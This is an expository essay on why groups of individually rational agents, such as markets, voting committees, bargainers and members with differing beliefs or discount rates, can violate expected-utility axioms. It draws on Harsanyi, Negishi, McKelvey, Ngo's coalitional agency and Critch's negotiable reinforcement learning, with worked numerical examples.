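Wealth can shift between traders without any gift or theft. When Maya and Tom each have $50 and both goods cost $1, Maya buys 40 apples and 10 loaves, and Tom buys 10 apples and 40 loaves. If the price of apples then doubles, Maya's goods are worth $90 and Tom's are worth $60. If they trade again at the new prices, they spend 56 per cent of their combined wealth on apples instead of 50.

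In the early 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that one can say little about how a group responds to prices. They studied excess demand, which is the amount of each good that a group wants minus the amount it already owns. Sonnenschein's *Market Excess Demand Functions* (1972) proved that, within some region of prices, any polynomial can be a group's excess demand for a particular good. Debreu and Mantel extended the result in 1974. If there are enough consumers relative to the number of goods, and prices stay within a bounded range above zero, excess demand can be any continuous function that depends only on relative prices and under which what the group wants to buy is worth the same as what it wants to sell. As Jackson and Yariv point out, the group may violate the weak axiom even though every member obeys it.

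These theorems keep the starting holdings fixed, so a market may have no utility function even if its past trades don't matter. But they show only that for any given pattern of demand, some group of ordinary consumers would produce it, not that real groups behave strangely. Hildenbrand and Grandmont later found that aggregate demand is more regular if the consumers are diverse enough.

### What a market does maximise

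In the dialogue, Soares argues that Wentworth has chosen the wrong outcomes for the market to rank. It might instead rank assignments, which specify who gets what, so that an apple for Maya can count differently from an apple for Tom. Negishi (1960), in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, had proved a theorem that partly supports this view. It says that a competitive equilibrium, in which everyone buys their best affordable bundle and supply meets demand, maximises a weighted sum

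α_1·U_1(x_1) + … + α_n·U_n(x_n)

over all the assignments that the available goods and technology allow. U_i is person i's utility function and x_i is their bundle. The weight α_i is inversely proportional to person i's marginal utility of income, the extra utility they would get from one more dollar.

For traders like Maya and Tom, the weights are their incomes, as GAMS (2009) notes in an example for its modelling software. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* describes such weights as following a "one dollar one vote" principle. If Maya and Tom trade only with each other, and Maya starts with 80 per cent of the 100 apples and 100 loaves, the weights are 80 and 20. The weighted sum of their utilities is then highest when Maya has about 94 apples and Tom about 6, and each has 50 loaves. Trade leads to the same division, at 68 cents an apple and 32 cents a loaf. If each starts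 with half of everything, the weights are equal, and Maya ends with 80 apples and 20 loaves.

Negishi starts with arbitrary weights and finds the assignment of goods that maximises the weighted sum of utilities. The price of each good is the amount by which one more unit would raise the sum. If someone's bundle costs more than their income at these prices, Negishi lowers their weight, and if it costs less, he raises it. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that there are weights at which every budget balances, and the resulting assignment is a competitive equilibrium.

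Soares is right that, in equilibrium, a single function ranks the market's assignment highest. Wentworth is also right, because that function depends on starting wealth. If Maya's share falls from 80 per cent to 50, the same two people with the same tastes maximise a different weighted sum. *The Economy's Potential* (2022) shows that each set of weights has exactly one equilibrium, and that the starting holdings determine which weights give everyone the right income. Sometimes several sets of weights give everyone the right income, and then even the starting holdings don't determine the function.

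Negishi assumes that each person's utility depends only on their own bundle and is continuous, increasing and concave (roughly, extra goods matter less as one gets more of them). He also assumes that production has no increasing returns, that everyone starts with some goods, and that nobody can influence prices. His assumptions about utility and production guarantee the convexity that the usual method of maximising a weighted sum requires. *Yquilibrium* (2023) points out that this method fails in economies without it.

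The weights closely follow existing wealth in some climate models, which divide the world into regions and add up the regions' utilities. With equal weights, moving consumption from rich regions to poor ones would raise the total, since poor regions gain more from an extra dollar. According to *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (2025), modellers use Negishi weights, under which no such transfer raises the total. In 1996 Nordhaus and Yang recalculated the weights for each period, so the weighted sum in their model also changes over time.

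### Whether history can excuse anything

State splitting makes the traveller's preferences consistent, but it could do the same for almost anyone's. For example, the candidate paid the dean $60 to swap contract A for C, C for B, and B for A. If the state includes the number of swaps he has made, holding A after three swaps is a different state from holding A before any. He never returns to an earlier state, so his preferences contain no cycle.

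A commenter on *Why Subagents?* worried that representation theorems prove too much if they apply to everything. Wentworth replied with an analogy from physics. Moving an electron between two points in an electric field takes the same energy along every path, but most mathematically possible fields don't have this property. Similarly, most possible patterns of preference contain cycles. The reply works if the points are fixed in advance. But if each point's label can include the path taken to reach it, the energy spent depends only on the label, and every field has the property.

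Two other exchanges under the essay show how splitting states can account for apparent counterexamples. One commenter imagined someone who, after getting any pizza topping, prefers every topping they haven't tried. Wentworth said a committee could represent this person if there were a state for each current topping combined with each set of toppings already tried. With ten toppings, that makes 5,120 states. He thought it better to describe this person as learning what they like. Another commenter proposed an agent with cyclic preferences that notices when it is repeating a cycle and stops. Wentworth answered that the agent's memory is part of its state, so the full state never repeats.

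Wentworth distinguishes the things a system chooses between, which someone could offer it in a trade, from the internal variables that drive its choices. The wealth distribution is internal because the market can't choose it, even though people can often observe it. This distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the objection, because nobody can offer the candidate a different number of past swaps either.

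The claim rules out some behavior if one specifies the hidden state before looking at the choices and that state can return to an earlier value. Two histories that lead to the same hidden state must then lead to the same choices, and no series of accepted trades can return the hidden state and the goods to where they started while leaving the system with less money. If the hidden state is a count of swaps, it never returns to an earlier value, so the claim rules out nothing.

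The traveller's last city can recur, so she must prefer New York again the next time she arrives from Washington. Wealth shares can also recur, so the pair must spend $68 of each $100 on apples whenever Maya has 80 per cent of the wealth, whether she inherited it or Tom's shop burned down. If an observer also knows that each trader spends a fixed proportion on apples, they can use this total and the $50 spent under an equal split to predict that the pair will spend $32 when Tom has 80 per cent.

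*The identification of preferences from equilibrium prices* (Chiappori, Ekeland and colleagues, 1999) shows a similar contrast for markets in general. If an observer can see how prices change with each person's holdings, the assumption that everyone maximises utility restricts how those prices can change. The observer can also work out each person's preferences, under a condition on how spending changes with income that excludes people like Maya and Tom. But if the observer sees only the total holdings, and there are at least as many people as goods, any smooth relationship between prices and totals is locally consistent with some group of utility maximisers. An observer therefore needs to know each person's holdings to test whether the traders in a market are coherent.

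## Committees that vote or bargain

Each member of a veto committee can refuse a change, and each trader in a market can refuse a trade, but many groups don't give their members this power. For example, the losing side of a board accepts the result of a vote, or two people toss a coin for something they both want. Such a group can rank options its members disagree about, so it need not have preference gaps. But it usually breaks one of the other axioms, and which one depends on how it decides.

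### Adding up utilities

A group can respect unanimity without breaking any of the axioms, but only in one way. The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, supposed that every member satisfies the expected-utility axioms, that the group does too, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities,

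U = w_1·u_1 + … + w_n·u_n,

apart from an added constant. For Harsanyi, U represented one person's moral judgments about society, but the mathematics applies to any group whose members agree on the probabilities.

These assumptions allow negative weights, so a group could count a member's happiness against an option. Harsanyi noted that ruling this out requires another postulate. It is enough to require that the group prefer one lottery to another whenever at least one member prefers it and no member prefers the other.

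Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give an intuitive proof. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least. Each gets a utility of 1 from a banana and 0 from a coconut, and the group's utility is 0 if both get coconuts. Now consider two lotteries that depend on a fair coin:

- Heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts.
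- Heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

Either way, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Both are indifferent between the lotteries, so the group must be too:

½·U(apple, strawberry) + ½·0 = ½·U(apple, coconut) + ½·U(coconut, strawberry).

Doubling both sides shows that the group's utility from the apple and strawberry together is the sum of its utilities from each alone. When Bob is certain to get a coconut, the group must rank lotteries as Ann does, so U(apple, coconut) is Ann's utility from an apple times a fixed weight. The same reasoning gives Bob a weight. The proof assumes that any fruit for Ann can be paired with any fruit for Bob. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that other proofs avoid this assumption, but then the weights may not be unique.

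If the pizza committee gives its two members equal weights, pepperoni and mushroom each score 1, so the committee is indifferent between them and no longer has a preference gap. It will then swap one for the other if a member who likes money gets a cent, and the member who loses their topping can't stop it. If the member who wants pepperoni has a weight of 2 and the other has a weight of 1, the committee prefers pepperoni. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine which weights a group should use, but it shows that a group that respects unanimity without maximising a weighted sum must break at least one axiom. The veto committee breaks completeness.

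### Majority voting

Suppose Rosa, Sam and Uma run a company and decide by majority vote where to put its office. From best to worst, they rank the cities as follows:

- Rosa: Austin, Boston, Chicago
- Sam: Boston, Chicago, Austin
- Uma: Chicago, Austin, Boston

Rosa and Uma prefer Austin to Boston, Rosa and Sam prefer Boston to Chicago, and Sam and Uma prefer Chicago to Austin. The group's preferences therefore form a cycle, although no member's own preferences do. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century mathematician who described it.

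A broker can charge the group for going around the cycle. The office starts in Austin, and the broker charges each of the three $1,000 per move, which is less than any of them would pay to get a city they like better. Sam and Uma vote to move to Chicago, Rosa and Sam vote to move to Boston, and Rosa and Uma vote to move back to Austin. Each is now $3,000 poorer, and all three would rather have stayed in Austin. A veto committee would have refused at least one of the moves.

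Foresight doesn't solve the problem, because Gustafsson's Upfront Money Pump works on the group as it did on the dean's candidate. The broker offers to leave the office in Austin for a fee. If the group declines, the broker will offer free moves to Boston and then Chicago. The group can see that declining would lead to Boston, so Rosa and Uma vote to pay.

Someone who controls the agenda can do more than collect fees. Suppose the same three people set budgets for research and advertising. Rosa wants to spend $10 million on each. Sam wants $14 million for research and $10 million for advertising, and Uma wants the reverse. Each votes for whichever option is closer to their ideal on a graph with one budget on each axis. The table gives these distances for a starting budget and three proposals that the group votes on in turn.

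| Proposal | Research ($m) | Advertising ($m) | Rosa's distance | Sam's distance | Uma's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting budget | 11.0 | 11.0 | 1.41 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| First | 12.9 | 12.9 | 4.10 | 3.10 | 3.10 |
| Second | 12.9 | 7.2 | 4.03 | 3.01 | 7.39 |
| Third | 7.2 | 7.2 | 3.96 | 7.35 | 7.35 |

Each proposal beats the one above it by two votes to one, but all three people prefer the starting budget to the last proposal.

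In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976), the political scientist Richard McKelvey showed that such paths are the normal case. Unless there is an equilibrium, meaning a proposal that no majority would replace, a series of majority votes can lead from any proposal to any other. His *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) extended the result to almost any continuous preferences, as long as no two members' preferences coincide even locally. Whoever sets the agenda can then reach virtually any outcome, including one that every member ranks below another available outcome.

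In practice, the agenda-setter may have less power. Feld, Grofman and Miller found in *Limits on Agenda Control* that moving a group toward the centre of its members' ideals is much easier than moving it away, and that plausible agendas probably end near the centre. The budget example also depends on people voting without looking ahead. If all three knew the full agenda, they would adopt the first proposal and reject the other two.

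### Coalitions that can block a choice

Majority voting satisfies independence. If Rosa prefers Austin to Boston, she also prefers a chance of Austin to the same chance of Boston, so mixing the same third option into both doesn't change anyone's vote. Voting also satisfies completeness if the group treats ties as indifference, but it can violate transitivity.

*Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory* (Hara, Ok and Riella, 2019) proves that a set of coalitions whose members maximise expected utility can represent any preference over lotteries that satisfies independence, whatever other axioms it breaks. The group ranks lottery p at least as high as lottery q exactly when every coalition has at least one member who does. A coalition can therefore block p in favour of q only if all its members prefer q.

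In a 2015 version of the paper, Hara and colleagues show how the coalitions determine which axioms hold. The table applies when the preferences are continuous and there are finitely many prizes.

| Coalitions | The group's preferences |
|---|---|
| A single coalition with one member | Satisfy all the expected-utility axioms |
| Each member forms a separate coalition | Transitive, but may have gaps |
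| Everyone belongs to a single coalition | Complete, but indifference may not be transitive |
| Any two coalitions share a member | Complete, but may contain cycles |
| One member belongs to every coalition | Complete, with no cycles of strict preference |

The second row describes the veto committee. In a majority vote among three people, the coalitions are the three possible pairs. There are no gaps because any two pairs share a member. A gap would need one pair that prefers p to q and another that prefers q to p, and the person in both pairs can't hold both preferences. But nobody belongs to all three pairs, so the group can have cycles.

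If Rosa's consent were necessary for every change, the coalitions would be Rosa with Sam and Rosa with Uma. The group could then strictly prefer one city to another only if Rosa did, and her ranking has no cycle, so the group's strict preferences would have none either. The group would stay in Austin, her favourite. Ruling out strict cycles while keeping the other axioms therefore requires one member to have a veto, which no other member needs to have. Hara and colleagues observe that decision-makers made up of several individuals routinely violate transitivity.

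### Bargaining over a prize

Suppose Ann and Bob both want a prize that they can't share, and each gets a utility of 1 from winning it and 0 from losing. A group that adds their utilities with equal weights assigns the same score, 1, to giving Ann the prize, giving Bob the prize, and tossing a fair coin for it, so the group has no reason to prefer the coin toss.

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), Peter Diamond objected to this consequence of Harsanyi's axioms because he thought society should prefer the coin, which gives both people a fair chance. One can reply that losing a fair toss is a different outcome from never having had a chance, so the two can have different utilities. This saves independence, but it could be used to excuse almost any preference, as could treating New York as a different outcome depending on which city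 the traveller came from.

Changing the rule can also capture Diamond's preference. Under the Nash bargaining solution, a group maximises the product of its members' expected gains over what they would get without an agreement. Here, Ann and Bob would both get nothing without an agreement. Giving the prize to either of them scores 1 × 0 = 0, while flipping a fair coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Every lottery has a score, so these preferences are complete and transitive, but they violate independence. The group prefers tossing the coin to giving Bob the prize. Now suppose each option happens with a 50 per cent chance, and Ann gets the prize otherwise. Independence requires the group to prefer the lottery that includes the coin toss. But that lottery gives Ann a 75 per cent chance and Bob a 25 per cent chance, which scores 0.1875. The other lottery gives each of them a 50 per cent chance, which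 scores 0.25, so the group prefers it.

Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, also rejects independence in his essays on what he calls geometric rationality. (Maximising the product of two utilities is the same as maximising their geometric mean.) He argues that rational agents should be able to lock in values such as fairness through prior agreements, or even agreements they would have made.

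The agreement matters because the group's preferences change once the coin lands. If Ann wins, giving her the prize scores 0 and tossing again scores 0.25, so the group wants to toss again. Ann objects, but the rule doesn't give her a veto. If Bob wins the second toss, the group wants a third. An outsider who charged them both a cent for each toss could keep collecting, and neither would ever get the prize.

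Ann and Bob avoid this problem if they choose a complete plan before the first toss and commit to following it whatever happens. They plan to toss once and give the winner the prize, because that scores 0.25 and paying for a second toss scores slightly less. Gustafsson's money pumps rely on the premise that an agent should consider only the options still open to it. Ann and Bob reject it, because their reason for giving Ann the prize is that Bob had a chance he no longer has. But after losing the toss, Bob gains nothing by keeping his word.

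### Ngo's case for coalitional agency

In *Coalitional agency*, AI researcher Richard Ngo (2024) asked what would make such agreements binding inside a single agent. He was writing about how an AI's goals might change over time, and he treated the goals as subagents that look after their own interests and bargain with each other. With no outside enforcer, a later version of the agent might break a burdensome promise made by a less intelligent earlier one. Ngo tentatively answered that an agent that breaks its past self's commitments can't expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now, so many agents might settle on keeping them. He called the whole approach speculative and vague, and his argument doesn't show what Bob would do if he never expected to bargain again.

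In 2025 Ngo set out a broader case. He wants a "scale-free" theory of agency, one that applies equally to the parts of a mind, people, companies and countries. Harsanyi's weighted sum would be the standard way to combine agents, but Ngo finds it too inflexible. In his example, Alice and Bob each value every extra cake as much as the last, so whoever has the larger weight gets all the cakes. If the weights are equal, their joint agent doesn't care who gets the cakes, and the smallest incentive could lead it to give them all to one person. Alice and Bob might want the joint agent to value fairness between them, but no choice of weights makes it do so. Ngo thinks this makes merging very risky when they can't foresee every decision the joint agent will face.

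A commenter replied that someone who values cakes this way would accept that risk. Suppose there are two people, and each is equally likely to be the cheaper one to supply. The budget buys eight cakes for the cheaper person, and cakes for the other cost twice as much. Maximising an equally weighted sum gives all eight cakes to the cheaper person, so each expects four. If the group instead waited to see who was cheaper and then maximised the product, it would buy four cakes for that person and two for the other. Each would then expect only three, so both would do better to agree in advance to the weighted sum.

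Ngo accepted the commenter's points about the idealised case but said that the deal fails if the bargaining is even slightly less ideal. Alice and Bob would each have a reason to overstate how hard it is to supply them with cake. Whoever learned that they would get no more cake would have a reason to leave. An ally of Alice's could also offer the pair cheaper pies on condition that Alice ate them, so that Bob's resources went towards feeding her. Ngo thinks a theory of agency should treat these practical problems as evidence that expected utility leaves something out.

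His concern about honesty also applies when nobody can leave. Often the only way to learn someone's utilities is to ask. Suppose Ann rates pizza 6 and curry 5, while Bob rates pizza 3 and curry 9. Adding the ratings gives curry 14 and pizza 9. But if Ann claims to rate pizza 10 and curry 0, pizza wins by 13 to 9. Bob can exaggerate too, and once both do, their ratings no longer show how strongly either prefers one dish.

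Ngo therefore expects members who can't guarantee each other's honesty to adopt an incentive-compatible procedure, meaning one that each member does best by following. In his simplest example, one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. The cutter can secure what they consider half the cake's value without trusting anyone. But this procedure isn't fully incentive-compatible. If Ann is cutting and knows that Bob cares only about icing, she can cut a small piece with slightly more than half the icing, which Bob will choose, and keep the large piece.

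Ngo's subagents would bargain over which decision procedure to use rather than over every possible outcome, since they can't foresee every decision. They might give each member sole authority over one kind of decision, choose a member at random, vote between two options, or let one member choose whom to delegate to. He suggests combining a prediction market for beliefs, an auction in which members bid for the right to carry out a plan and collect its reward, and a vote on values. For the vote he favours random ballots, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

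Such a collection of procedures may not be an agent. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit wants a theory in which the whole is the same type of mathematical object as its parts. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract does not meet this requirement. Ngo also sees the problem and hopes to treat the market's prices as the whole agent's beliefs and the result of the vote as its goals.

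A commenter on Kulveit's essay proposed a test for whether a group has a goal. A decision shows intent if it is the single best choice for some utility function and some beliefs about what each choice would lead to. Two players who each toss a coin may each be trying to outguess the other. But when nothing else is uncertain, no shared utility function makes the pair of tosses better than every definite pair of choices. By this test, Ann and Bob's coin toss for the prize doesn't show a collective goal, although both may have good reason to agree to it.

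### Choosing a leader at random

Another critic argued that coalitions like Ngo's are inherently unstable, because the subagents could choose a leader at random from among themselves. The coalition would then maximise the leader's expected utility and satisfy all the axioms.

Ngo replied that a random leader is very far from the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where no member can do better without another doing worse. He is right if the members can divide what they want and value each extra unit less. Suppose Ann and Bob both want a cake, and each has a utility equal to the square root of their share. If a randomly chosen leader takes the whole cake, each has an expected utility of 0.5. Dividing it equally gives each about 0.71. But if they want a single prize they can't share, choosing a leader at random is the same as tossing a coin for it, and no alternative is better for both.

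He granted that coalitions can collapse, as countries often fall into dictatorship, but said that countries that avoid dictatorship tend to overtake those that don't. It is unclear whether this loose analogy carries over to the parts of a mind.

The argument from the Pareto frontier also counts against Ngo's own view. Another commenter pointed out that two merging AIs would want to reach the frontier, and that the merged agents that reach it are those that maximise expected utility. A single weighted sum picks out the bargain where the frontier curves, as with the shared cake. If the frontier is flat, as with the prize, the members can toss a coin to decide which utility function the merged agent will have. So a poor result from a random leader is not an argument against a weighted sum whose weights the members negotiate. To argue against that kind of sum, Ngo has to rely on his points about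 honesty, broken promises and decisions nobody foresaw.

Voting by random ballot is close to choosing a leader at random, because if members vote for their favourites, the rule in effect draws one ballot and gives that member their way. Ngo expects members to do better by agreeing to switch their votes to a compromise, though he notes that this encourages them to start from extreme positions to win more concessions. If they can't agree, they still get a random leader.

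## Members who differ in beliefs or patience

Harsanyi's theorem lets a group respect unanimity by adding up its members' utilities, but it assumes that they agree on the probabilities. Members who disagree about the facts can want the same plan for opposite reasons, and a single agent with one set of beliefs may then be unable to want that plan. Even members who agree about the facts can differ in how much they care about the future. In both cases the group can be incoherent even though every member is coherent.

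### Two forecasts and one cake

Ann and Bob will share a cake tomorrow, and each one's utility is the share they eat. Ann thinks the chance of rain is 0.8, and Bob thinks it is 0.2. An even split is worth 0.5 to each. They could agree instead that Ann gets the whole cake if it rains and Bob gets it if the day is dry. Ann expects 0.8 from this plan, and so does Bob, because he thinks the chance of a dry day is 0.8. So both prefer it to the even split.

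Suppose the pair tries to decide as one Bayesian, with a single probability of rain and a weighted sum of the two utilities. If plans can leave some cake uneaten, some plans will differ only in what Ann gets. Bob doesn't care which of these the pair chooses, so the pair should rank them as Ann does. To her, one slice if it rains is worth four slices if it stays dry, and the pair agrees only if its own probability of rain is 0.8. By the same reasoning, to match Bob's ranking of plans that differ only in what he gets, the pair needs a probability of 0.2. The probability can't be both, so the pair must give one person's utility a weight of zero.

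Whether Ann and Bob, as a pair, can act like a single Bayesian depends on how strong the unanimity condition is. If the pair only has to prefer what both members strictly prefer, it can adopt Ann's beliefs and utility and ignore Bob. If it must also prefer any plan that is better for Bob and no worse for Ann, it can't ignore him, and no single Bayesian's preferences meet the condition.

Three general results follow this pattern. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979), the group forms its beliefs from its members' beliefs alone and its values from their values alone. The group must also adopt any belief that all its members share, and its decisions must always be Pareto optimal. The only procedures that meet all these conditions copy one member's beliefs.

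In *On the Shared Preferences of Two Bayesian Decision Makers* (1989), Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish considered two people who differ in both beliefs and utilities but agree that one prize is better than another. They found that the only Bayesians who hold every strict preference the two people share are those two people themselves. A committee in which each person has a veto can keep all the shared preferences and leave gaps elsewhere. But if it fills those gaps in a Bayesian way, its preferences will be identical to one member's.

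Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian aggregation*, extended the problem to larger groups whose members satisfy Leonard Savage's axioms. He assumed some minimal agreement among the members, and that either their probabilities or their utilities are affinely independent. Probabilities are affinely independent when no member's probabilities are a weighted average of the others', with weights that sum to one but may be negative. Under the weaker unanimity conditions, some form of dictatorship follows. Under the strongest, if the members' probabilities are independent, the group can be Bayesian only if everyone has the same utilities, and if their utilities are independent, only if everyone has the same probabilities. Without independence, a Bayesian group may be able to follow more than one member.

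### Critch's shifting weights

The pair can still follow one plan if it doesn't try to settle on a single forecast. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two players who jointly build a machine to act for them. It calls a policy Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for both players, each judging by their own beliefs.

His proof has two steps. Since the machine can choose between policies at random, the pairs of expected utilities it can offer form a convex region. Each point on the region's efficient edge maximises a weighted sum w_A·E_A[u_A] + w_B·E_B[u_B], in which each player's expectation uses that player's own probabilities. One can then divide each expectation according to what the machine might observe. After an observation o, an optimal policy maximises

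w_A·P_A(o)·E_A[u_A | o] + w_B·P_B(o)·E_B[u_B | o],

where P_A(o) is the probability that Ann gave to o in advance. The original weights never change, but the factors that multiply the utilities do. They grow, relative to the other player's, for whoever predicted the observations better.

If Ann and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each and it rains, her factor is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and his is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The machine counts her utility four times as much as his and gives her the cake. If it stays dry, the factors are reversed and Bob gets the cake. If they had made the same forecasts for each of two independent days and it had rained on both, the machine would count Ann's utility sixteen times as much as Bob's. When the players share all their beliefs, the ratio between their factors never changes and the policy reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

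The joint policy does maximise an expected utility, though in an invented problem. In that problem, nobody sees how a fair coin lands. If it lands heads, the chance of rain is 0.8 and only Ann's share of the cake matters; if it lands tails, the chance is 0.2 and only Bob's share matters. An agent who believed this would give Ann the cake in the rain, because rain makes heads 80 per cent likely. The plan has an expected utility of 0.8 in this problem, compared with 0.5 for an even split. The agent would have no reason to abandon its plan halfway through, so the machine has none either.

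But the story ties what is true to what is valuable, so one can't separate it into a belief about the weather and a fixed utility for shares of cake. The machine strictly prefers that Ann eat the cake when it rains and that Bob eat it when it's dry. One could describe the machine as thinking rain 50 per cent likely and having different tastes in different weather. The machine then resembles the committee member in Nau's framework who may value an umbrella more when it rains.

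Critch's own example shows what is lost when a machine's weights are fixed. Half a cake is worth 20 to each player and a whole cake is worth 30. One player is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the machine's sensors, and the other is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. Each player therefore expects 27 from a policy of giving the whole cake to whoever guessed the colour correctly. A machine with fixed weights splits the cake if neither weight exceeds two-thirds, which gives each player 20. If one player's weight is higher than that, that player gets the whole cake. At exactly two-thirds the machine may do either, but the player with less weight still can't expect more than 20. With Ann and Bob's simpler utilities and equal weights, every division has the same total, so a fixed-weight machine might carry out their plan by luck, but Critch's numbers rule this out.

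The theorem doesn't specify the starting weights, and a policy that serves only Ann counts as optimal. It also assumes that each player knows the other's beliefs and has finished learning from them. If Bob based his forecast on a satellite picture that Ann hadn't seen, she should want to look at it before she bets her cake.

Critch speculates that a person who approximated a policy like this would care about different things after observing the world, and might experience the change as discovering the answer to a moral question.

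### Averaging the forecasts

A group could also average its members' beliefs and accept sometimes overruling them. In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) shows that the usual average causes another problem when the group gets new information.

His example is a dispute between two gentlemen who may fight a duel. Either the first is stronger, the second is stronger, or the second has a better weapon. The first gentleman gives these probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, and the second gives them 0.15, 0.15 and 0.70. The group averages these to get 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40. Both men then learn that the second does not have a better weapon. If the group updates its averages by Bayes' rule, it gives the first gentleman a 0.83 chance of being stronger. If each man updates separately and the group averages the results, it gives him a 0.72 chance.

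A bookmaker can profit from the difference. Before learning about the second gentleman's weapon, the group will pay 83 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if the first gentleman is stronger, with a refund if the second has a better weapon. If the group learns that he doesn't, it will sell the ticket for 73 cents and lose ten cents. If he does, the refund lets it break even. A suitable side bet on whether he has a better weapon makes the loss certain.

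Geometric averaging removes the discrepancy. For each possibility the group multiplies the two probabilities, takes the square root, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Bayes' rule then gives the same answer before or after averaging. Dietrich proves that if there are at least three states, this way of combining beliefs, along with a weighted sum of utilities, is the only continuous one that always updates properly and respects unanimity among members who hold the same beliefs. (The weights in the geometric average may be unequal.)

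That last condition is much weaker than Harsanyi's. Both gentlemen value winning at 1 and having no duel at 0, but the first values losing at −5 and the second values it at 0. Before the news, the first expects to gain 0.10 from the duel and the second expects to gain 0.85. The group with geometric beliefs expects to lose 0.74, so it refuses.

### Agreement for conflicting reasons

The group does not seem to have wronged the two gentlemen, and Mongin explained why in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (written in 1997, published in 2015). He called unanimity spurious when people agree on what to do but not on why. He argued that a preference alone gives an outside observer no reason to rank one option above another, so the observer has to look at the members' reasons. If those conflict, their agreement carries no authority. *Philippe Mongin 1950–2020*, an obituary, gives the example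 of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

Members can also disagree about values. Dietrich imagines citizens who all want their state to leave a union. Some want it to be open to the world, others want it to be isolated, and each group thinks independence will bring about what it wants.

Both players prefer the colour bet to splitting the cake only because they disagree. On any single forecast, their expected utilities from the bet add up to 30, compared with 40 from the split. If the chance of red is between one-third and two-thirds, both would be better off with half the cake. But each expects 27 from the bet by their own forecast. At least one of them is badly wrong about the sensors, and an adviser who knew only that would have reason to recommend the split.

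Mongin's observer is a policy-maker or moralist who judges the agreement from outside, whereas Critch's players have to consent to the machine. Critch points out that if they can't agree on its policy, they may build separate machines that compete. He is right that if they refuse the bet, they give up a gain they expect by their own beliefs. But this doesn't show that the bet is good for them, and a parent could reasonably stop two children from making it.

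Refusing can also leave the group worse off if its members remain free to deal with outsiders. Suppose Ann and Bob settle on half the cake each, and a middleman visits them separately. He offers to add 0.4 of a cake to Ann's half if it rains, in return for her half if it doesn't. She expects 0.72 of a cake on average from this deal, so she accepts. He offers Bob the same deal with the weather reversed, and Bob accepts too. Whether or not it rains, the middleman takes 0.5 from one of them, gives 0.4 to the other, and keeps 0.1. If they had bet directly with each other, the winner would have had the whole cake and the loser would have been no worse off. So conflicting beliefs expose a group to a sure loss unless it settles such bets internally or stops its members from making them elsewhere.

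Several writers have looked for a unanimity condition that excludes only the spurious cases. Dietrich describes a 2004 proposal by Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler to count unanimity only when the options depend on events whose probabilities everyone agrees on. A group can satisfy this condition by taking ordinary averages of its members' beliefs and utilities. Dietrich objects that people may reach the same probability through conflicting beliefs about something else, so he requires agreement on everything. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) studies members who each consider a range of probabilities plausible, and avoids a similar impossibility by applying its unanimity condition only to members with common tastes.

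### Patient and impatient members

Ruth and Leo share a house and decide together about things they both enjoy, such as heating. They get the same utility from a unit of heating now, and they agree on the facts. But Ruth's discount factor is 0.9, so she values a benefit next period at 90 per cent of the same benefit now, while Leo's is 0.3. They choose whatever gives the highest sum of their utilities.

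| Choice | 10 units sooner | 15 units one period later |
|---|---|---|
| Now or next period | 10 + 10 = 20 | 15 × (0.9 + 0.3) = 18 |
| In five periods or in six | 10 × (0.9⁵ + 0.3⁵) ≈ 5.93 | 15 × (0.9⁶ + 0.3⁶) ≈ 7.98 |

The pair takes the 10 units if they are available now, but prefers the 15 if both dates are far enough away, even though neither member's preference changes. Ruth would always wait, since 15 next period is worth 13.5 to her, and Leo never would, since it is worth 4.5 to him. When the choice is five periods away, Leo hardly cares about the outcome, so Ruth's preference determines the pair's. When the fifth period arrives, he cares as much as she does, and the pair takes the 10.

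An outsider can profit from the reversal. Suppose the pair is due to receive 10 units in period five. In period zero, the outsider offers 15 units in period six instead, for an immediate fee of half a unit. The fee lowers the pair's summed utility by 1 and the swap raises it by about 2.05, so the pair accepts. In period five, the outsider offers 10 units immediately in exchange for the pair's claim on the 15 units plus another half-unit fee. Accepting gives the pair a summed utility of 19, compared with 18 for waiting, so it accepts again. The pair ends up with the 10 units it was originally due, minus the two half-unit fees.

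Ruth and Leo would refuse the first trade if they foresaw the second, but they still wouldn't get the 15 units the pair wants in period zero. A veto committee would refuse both trades even without foresight, because Leo loses from the first and Ruth from the second.

Jackson and Yariv proved in *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2011, final version 2015) that the trouble isn't specific to adding utilities. They assumed that each member discounts at a constant rate, that no two members have the same discount factor, and that the group has a smooth utility function over streams of common consumption. If such a group respects unanimity and is time consistent, it must have the preferences of one member. Time consistency here means that the group's ranking of two streams doesn't change when both move one period later, and doesn't depend on periods in which the streams are the same.

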